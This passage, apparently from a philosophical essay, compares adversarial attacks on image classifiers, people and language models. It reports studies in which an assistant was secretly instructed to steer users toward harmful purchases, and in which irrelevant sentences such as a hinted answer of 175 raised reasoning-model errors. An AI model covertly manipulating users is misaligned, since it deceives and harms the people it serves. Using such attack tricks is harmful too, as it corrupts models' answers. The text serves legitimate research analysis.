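Veerabadran and colleagues also tried changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps, with no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted copy. With changes of 2 steps, they chose the copy that the attack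 predicted 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network not used to design the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

Even with changes of 16 steps, people made few errors when asked what a picture showed. Someone who finds one omelette slightly more catlike than another does not believe that either is a cat. The alteration affects their answer only because the question gives them no better basis for choosing, so we need not change our description of their beliefs.

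### Guessing what the machine saw

Some adversarial images are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as, say, a baseball. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the machine's label for such images. In the first of eight experiments, people chose between the machine's label and a random alternative for each of 48 images, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When other participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the machine more often than chance.

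That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone could beat chance by matching the machine on just two of 48 images. The average person matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched it on as many as half.

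Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. For an image of a bright orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano, the new alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten images, people chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they had chosen it 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. So people can often see some resemblance between the image and the machine's label, but not enough to justify such confidence.

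Zhou and Firestone partly excuse the classifier's mistakes because it has to pick the best label on its list. People can distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog, but a classifier can't. The carpenter in front of the Müller-Lyer figure can say both that one line looks longer and that the lines are equal, whereas a classifier can give only one answer. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they note that such changes may be too faint for human eyes to detect, or even for a computer screen to display. If so, people avoid the error because they can't see the changes, which reveals little about how they recognise objects.

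### Changes that alter what people see

Researchers obtained much larger effects on people by designing the changes with networks that resist attacks. Developers make these robust networks by adversarial training, which means generating altered images during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and gave them nine categories to choose from. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the changes were designed with a robust network, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When those changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

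It is less clear that the people tested by Gaziv and colleagues were mistaken. The researchers limited the overall distance between the original and the altered image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 30, compared with about 130 between two typical photographs. But a distance of 30, spread evenly over 150,528 values, shifts each one by about 20 brightness steps, while attacks on networks that take images of this size often allow no more than 4. With changes that large, an algorithm may be able to add recognisable parts of a bird to a picture of a dog, and "bird" may then be a fair answer. Elsayed and colleagues could rely on unhurried viewers to say what a picture showed, but in Gaziv and colleagues' study a somewhat longer look didn't restore the original answer. The changes were still remarkably effective for their size, whereas blending in a real photograph of the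 target category, within the same limit, had no effect on people.

### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why networks are so easy to fool. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. They asked which part of that space a network confidently labels "cat", with a probability above 90%. To collect such images, they started from random static and repeatedly adjusted the numbers to raise the probability until it passed 90%. With ordinary networks, the results still looked like static to people.

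They then estimated how many dimensions these images occupy, using two measures. The first, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions. It is 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if almost all the variation lies in one direction. The second measure compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower limit when the number of dimensions is large.

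| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an ordinary network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 dimensions against about 20, takes one number from each measure, but the gap is very large on either.

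A region with more dimensions tends to be closer to other points. A fly at a random spot in a room is likely to be nearer to a sheet hung across the room than to a wire strung across it. Salvatore and colleagues model the region as an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width add (*D* − *d*)/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. When *D* = 3,072, that is about 509 for *d* = 20 but only 2 for *d* = 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited extent in its own dimensions can add to this distance. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gained dimensions. If a network's cat region is close to nearly every point, it is also close to nearly every photograph of a dog, and a small change to the photograph can move it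 into the cat region.

To be near most points in a space, a region must be large as well as have many dimensions. A speck of dust, for example, has three dimensions but is far from most of the room.

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this in 18 networks. The least robust failed under attack on every test image, while the most robust withstood a set of powerful attacks on more than 70% of them. The more robust networks did have regions with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them to, and those regions were farther from random static. In the most robust networks, a few of the collected images looked to people like horses, dogs or deer.

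These two findings are less independent than they seem. The search starts from static, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If the network's region is nearby, the search soon stops and the images keep most of that variation. The short distance may therefore partly cause the high dimension, rather than result from it. The 90% threshold is also harder to reach for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. This may push their searches farther from the static.

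### The missing human measurement

A more basic problem with this comparison is that nobody measured people. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs of cats and used them to represent everything a person would call a cat. But people also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and noisy pictures. If the researchers had counted only the photographs that a network calls cats, the network's participation ratio would also have been about 10.

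Including noisy pictures might not raise the human figure much. If photographs of cats varied equally in ten directions, with a variance of 18 in each, adding random grain with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range would make them vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Yet the participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 14. A measure that counted every variation, however slight, would give people the full 3,072, since people still see a cat when any one colour value changes imperceptibly. The size of the gap therefore depends on the measure, but at least part of it is real, because people don't confidently see cats in static.

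In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the opposite mismatch by distorting photographs heavily while making sure that a network still labelled them correctly. The network remained 100% accurate on CIFAR-10 images so distorted that a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. A trial with only five participants suggested that people also did worse than the first network.

### Why nobody can search a person the same way

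To attack a network, researchers use its weights to calculate how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the output, and then adjust the image accordingly. Gaziv and colleagues repeated this between 200 and 2,000 times for each image. To get the same information from a person, researchers would have to change one value at a time and ask for a judgement after each change. At one judgement every two seconds, a single round of 150,528 judgements would take about 84 hours, and the person would hardly ever notice a difference.

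These experiments tested people on image changes designed using networks, so they can't show how vulnerable people would be to changes designed to fool people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological vision may have weaknesses peculiar to each individual, which stay hidden because targeting one observer is so difficult. There is some theoretical reason to expect human weaknesses. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved, for a simple artificial data set with many dimensions, that how often a classifier errs limits how far its errors can be from typical inputs, whatever its design. People also sometimes misidentify things, but nobody knows whether a similar limit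 holds for human vision and ordinary scenes.

The comparison is fairer if whoever alters the images has no direct access to the network, just as they have none to a person's brain. The experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues comes close to this, because the researchers designed the changes on other networks, without direct access to the people or the network they tested. The network still followed the changes far more often, at 85.3% compared with 52% for people. Some of the gap may arise because one network resembles another more than it resembles a brain, but unequal access can't explain it.

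A cruder search might work on people. Reznik and colleagues generated their images without looking inside the networks, in up to 500 rounds of 22 candidates each, or 11,000 images. With people, the search would probably take many more judgements, because it needs exact probabilities and a person gives only one answer at a time. At two seconds per image, a volunteer could judge 11,000 images in about six hours.

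### Robust networks still sort images differently

Despite the success of Gaziv and colleagues, a network that resists attacks can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues took four highly robust networks and generated 1,008 images on which two of them disagreed, usually with high confidence. For example, one might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images designed to expose its errors, each network agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85 to 87% of the time.

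The average of 50% follows from the design, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. Individual networks could still have differed, but none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images. On average, they agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the rest.

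*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), an earlier comparison of 118 networks, supports the same conclusion. Similarity to activity in primate brains explained at most 13% of the variation in the networks' robustness, and similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%.

These results are compatible with the large effects that robust networks can have on people. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for images within a small distance of each photograph, but does not specify how to classify images farther away. A network could therefore resist an attacker's small changes and still make other errors that people would not anticipate.

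### Useful patterns or artefacts?

How we should describe a fooled network depends partly on what it detects in the altered image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it detects patterns that help to predict categories in ordinary photographs, but that people can't see and small changes can disrupt. In one experiment, they altered each image so that a network put it in a chosen wrong category, labelled the image with that category, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network classified ordinary photographs well. It must have learned from patterns that people miss, since what people could see in the images contradicted the labels. When the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training images, the networks they trained were harder to fool but less accurate.

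On this account, an attacker who alters a picture of a dog plants real evidence for "cat" in it. We could then describe the network as drawing a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, much as a detective may reason well from planted fingerprints and still accuse the wrong person.

Buckner accepts that the patterns are predictive but replies that they may still be artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph can reveal where the sun was, yet the streaks come from the camera and not from anything in the scene. We understand cameras well enough to discount the flare. Buckner argues that researchers need a comparable theory for neural networks before they can say which of these patterns are features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a test. If the hidden patterns are as useful as the visible ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations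 of images from them alone. The paper concludes that the hidden patterns are less useful and does not count them as real features.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an observer can repair the intentional description by crediting the network with information that people lack, much as we explain a dog's behaviour by what it can smell. If the patterns are artefacts, the error comes from the network's underlying mechanism, and the intentional description doesn't explain it. In either case, a user who has only the picture can't see the pattern and so can't tell when the network is about to go wrong.

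### From image classifiers to language models

Few people would say that a program that sorts photographs into ten classes has beliefs, so its errors are relevant to the human precedent only if chat models share its weakness. Vision-language models may share it directly, since many of them process images through a component like CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched strongly to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" occupied more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. A caption of random letters gave about the same result.

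For text, the geometrical argument is still a conjecture. Salvatore and colleagues think that, for any word, enormous numbers of meaningless sequences would probably lead a language model to produce that word confidently. They haven't measured this, though they cite earlier work that used such sequences to attack language models.

Text also can't be altered as finely as images. An attacker can shift every value in a picture by an invisible amount, but can't make the word "cat" one per cent more like "dog". Changes to a prompt are therefore usually visible, even if they look irrelevant. For the same reason, the sum in which 150,528 tiny shifts changed the answer from "cat" to "dog" doesn't apply to the words a user types.

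Unlike a classifier, a chat model doesn't have to choose from a fixed list, so it can answer that a picture looks like static, or that something in it faintly resembles a cat. If it says "cat", the user can ask where the ears are. A model that then takes its answer back is a little like someone who sees a dog in a cloud. If it instead describes ears that aren't there, the error has spread to its other statements about the picture, which is much harder to excuse by how the picture looks.

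## Steering human choices and model reasoning

Most of the changes that fooled image networks had little effect on people, perhaps because researchers had designed them using networks rather than people. One way around this is to train a network to imitate people, then search for attacks on that network. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

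### An adversary that practised on imitation players

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small network to predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation player by trial and error. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people. The adversary had to learn from recorded behaviour because nobody can read the workings of a player's brain, and practising on live players would have taken too long. In the first game it trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would have taken 500 hours with live players if each step needed one two-second choice.

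In that game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither was better overall. After training on a model that imitated 484 earlier players, it got 157 new players to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. It did this by placing the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to choose the target and miss them.

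Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times in 100 and finds 22 of its rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds 3. For that player, the target gives a reward 31% of the time and the other square 10%. The player sensibly concludes from this rigged sample that the target is better. That belief is false, and we can predict the player's later choices from it, so this isn't a leak.

The second game tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape but not a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and got no feedback on the player's performance. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is a 23% increase, but only from 2.7% to 3.3% of trials. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes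 late in the game, when people make more errors, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put players on their guard. The extra errors look like slips, since the players knew the rule and were presumably trying to follow it.

The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than the random partner did. A random partner is easy to beat, though, and the experiment doesn't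 show how the adversary compares with a human trying to exploit the other player.

In the later paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to people's choices in two games of this kind to find out what a hostile reward schedule changes. They looked at the preference a player would settle into if one option kept going unrewarded. Under the hostile schedule, the chance of choosing that option rose from about 44% to about 75% (from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds), so losses no longer put players off, although 36% of players resisted. A player's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of −0.60, but some of that correlation may only mean that players who started out against an option had further to move.

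### An assistant with a hidden aim

Talking to people can steer them too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers told one version of the assistant to act in the user's interest and another to secretly promote a particular harmful option. They gave a third version the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

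People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the purchasing decisions with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was far lower, though the paper reports it as 28.3% in its results section and 35.8% in its abstract. On emotional problems, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made almost no difference.

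The participants couldn't look up the products, which were imaginary and had no brand names, and they weren't spending their own money. Real shoppers might have been more careful. But the intentional description still explains what the participants did. They wanted a good tracker, and they believed an assistant that was misleading them.

### A sentence about cats

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for irrelevant sentences that make models answer maths problems wrongly, even though such sentences give no reason to change an answer. The researchers started with 1,618 problems that the model DeepSeek V3 could solve. GPT-4o suggested additions to each problem and revised them up to 20 times in response to V3's answers. V3 then got 574 of the problems wrong. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering, failed on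 114 of those 574. When the researchers checked by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1 had gone wrong on about 80% of these. By those figures, about 55 of the 114 failures were genuine.

The researchers then chose three additions that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 problems, the additions raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8%.

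This threefold increase overstates the effect of any one sentence, because Rajeev and colleagues counted an error if any of the three additions produced a wrong answer. If R1 errs on 1.5% of problems in a single attempt, three attempts with nothing added could produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems. Taken separately, the question about 175 doubled R1's errors, the savings advice raised them by 70%, and the sentence about cats made no difference.

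The question about 175 also comes closest of the three to being relevant, since it sounds like a hint from whoever set the problem. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61 without the question. With the question added, it ran into a contradiction, wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175, and gave 175. A student who trusted the examiner might do the same. The additions also made R1 write more, at least doubling the length of about 16% of its answers, an effect that resembles Stroop interference in people.

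### Distraction in newer models

In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found that irrelevant information dramatically lowered models' accuracy on school maths. Stronger models still have the problem, at least when the distraction is longer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added an unrelated document or chat history to questions from a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test. These are the scores of three models:

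| Model and subject | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maths | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, maths | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, science | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 |

The competition has only 30 problems a year, so a drop of six points is about two problems. The science test is several times longer, so Gemini's 12-point drop is less likely to be due to chance.

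It is unclear whether reasoning at length protects models from distraction. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distracting details in Bangla maths problems lowered the scores of reasoning models by 14 to 20 points and those of some ordinary models by as many as 41. Lee and colleagues found that when distractions were present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. But models may also write more when they are already confused, so the longer reasoning could be a result of the confusion rather than its cause. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

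### The same kind of distraction in people

Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore the sentences the researchers added, but they report no test of this. Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) ran the nearest test in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* They gave counting problems to GPT-4 and to 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 with experience of maths competitions. In one version of each problem, they added irrelevant information. For example, they added to a problem about three girls sharing out nine pearls that the girls were divers who could hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. GPT-4's score fell from 82% to 77%, and the students' from 78% to 64%.

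Neither drop was statistically significant, and the student scores cover only the best five in each group of seven. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people simply ignore such sentences. The students did better, however, on some problems that the researchers had rewritten as stories. In one, a knight could take any of three roads to a town, choose among seven horses there, and then take any of five roads to the next town. All five students correctly counted 15 routes, while GPT-4 failed all five times because it multiplied by the number of horses.

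### What an attack costs and where it works

Rajeev and colleagues' search covered 1,618 problems with up to 20 attempts at each, so it needed at most 32,360 altered questions, which a program can submit without supervision. Anyone can add the resulting sentences to any maths problem. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records from hundreds of people for each game, and each adversary worked only in the game it was trained on.

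But some attacks on people take little preparation and work on different problems. Sabour and colleagues wrote a prompt, and the assistant adapted its arguments to six problems. It needed no new records of human behaviour, probably because GPT-4o had already learned from human writing how people persuade one another. The manipulative assistants also had a much larger effect, raising the rate of harmful purchasing choices by at least 24 percentage points, while the three additions to R1's problems together raised its error rate by three points. However, the tasks are very different, because R1 could check its answer against the problem, while the shoppers had little to rely on except the assistant's word. A fairer comparison would make a model the customer and give it the same misleading advice.

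### Why copies share a weakness

Every copy of a model uses the same trained weights, so a sentence that makes an error more likely in one copy does so in all of them, given the same prompt and settings. An attacker can therefore practise on one copy for as long as they like and then use the attack on someone else's copy.

The copies won't always give the same answer, because models usually generate text partly at random. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) repeatedly asked eight Claude and GPT models 100 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gave the right answer 80.3% of the time, but was right every time on only 74% of the questions. So on some questions, the copies all have the same chance of error, but some may answer correctly while others don't.

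If a trick works on 30% of attempts against a model, an attacker who tries it in ten new conversations has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If a trick always works on 30% of people and never on the rest, trying it ten times on the same person still gives a 30% chance.

People's brains differ because of their genes and experience, so an attack that works on one person may work less well on another. Dezfouli and colleagues found that their adversaries did better against the type of learner they were trained on. They trained one adversary against a simple mathematical rule for learning from rewards and another against a model that imitates people. The first steered the simple rule to the target 73% of the time, but the imitation only 58% of the time. The second steered the imitation to the target 76% of the time and the simple rule 55% of the time.

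People share some weaknesses, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows, and different models can too. An attack found on DeepSeek V3 worked on R1 about 20% of the time, although the two models come from the same family. All eight of Tang's models failed three questions in every run. Tang did not formally compare the models with people, so faulty questions could also explain those failures.

### Noticing the trick

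A person who realises that an assistant has misled them can stop listening to it and warn others, but few people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment seem to have realised. Among those who discussed purchases, 13% of people with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, as did 29% of people whose assistant also had the list of tactics. Among those who discussed emotional problems, fewer than 10% did so with either assistant. Others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

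A model can also identify a sentence as irrelevant. Shi and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information helped, although Lee and colleagues got little or no benefit from prompts when the distractions were longer. But unless developers have given it a memory, a model usually doesn't retain what it worked out in an earlier conversation, so it can repeat a slip it has already caught.

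Lasting improvement usually requires retraining. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training models on problems with strong distractors helped them even on problems unlike those in the training set. Lee and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's average score in the presence of random chats from 34.8 to 40.8 by rewarding it for picking out the useful information. After retraining, a developer can update every copy of a model at once, whereas people have to learn about a fraud one by one.

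### Belief or trust?

If a bank clerk accepts a forged cheque, the bank may stop letting her approve payments, but it won't conclude that she has no beliefs. The forgery worked because she believed the cheque was genuine. Similarly, players in the trust game sent more money after generous repayments, presumably because they expected more to follow. On this view, we have reason to trust an exploitable person less, but they are still an agent. Being deceivable can even be evidence of belief, if the deception works by giving the victim misleading reasons and stops working once they learn the truth. Attackers can also defeat a model's safety training, which is a good reason to limit what the model may do, whether or not it has beliefs.

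The opposite answer is that exploitability counts against belief as well. On Dennett's view of belief, an opponent who can make the intentional description fail at will removes much of the reason for using it. How much depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose the description predicts a model's answers 98% of the time in ordinary use and 20% of the time under attack. Overall, it is right 97.9% of the time if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, but only 59% of the time if half are. An interpretationist might then say that the model has beliefs in ordinary use but not under attack, which would be an odd thing to say about a person. A realist would ask instead whether the attack changes what the model believes or only stops its beliefs from controlling its answers.

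The second answer has force only against attacks that work often without giving the model any reason to change its answer. It would be strongest if the attacker could also choose which false answer the model gives. None of the three sentences used on R1 is close to being such an attack. The question about 175 can suggest a particular answer, but it works partly as a hint. The sentence about cats gives no reason to change the answer, but it had no effect on R1. Even counting every error that any of the three produced, R1 solved 95.5% of the problems, so someone who assumed that R1 knew how to solve them and was trying to would usually have predicted its answer correctly.
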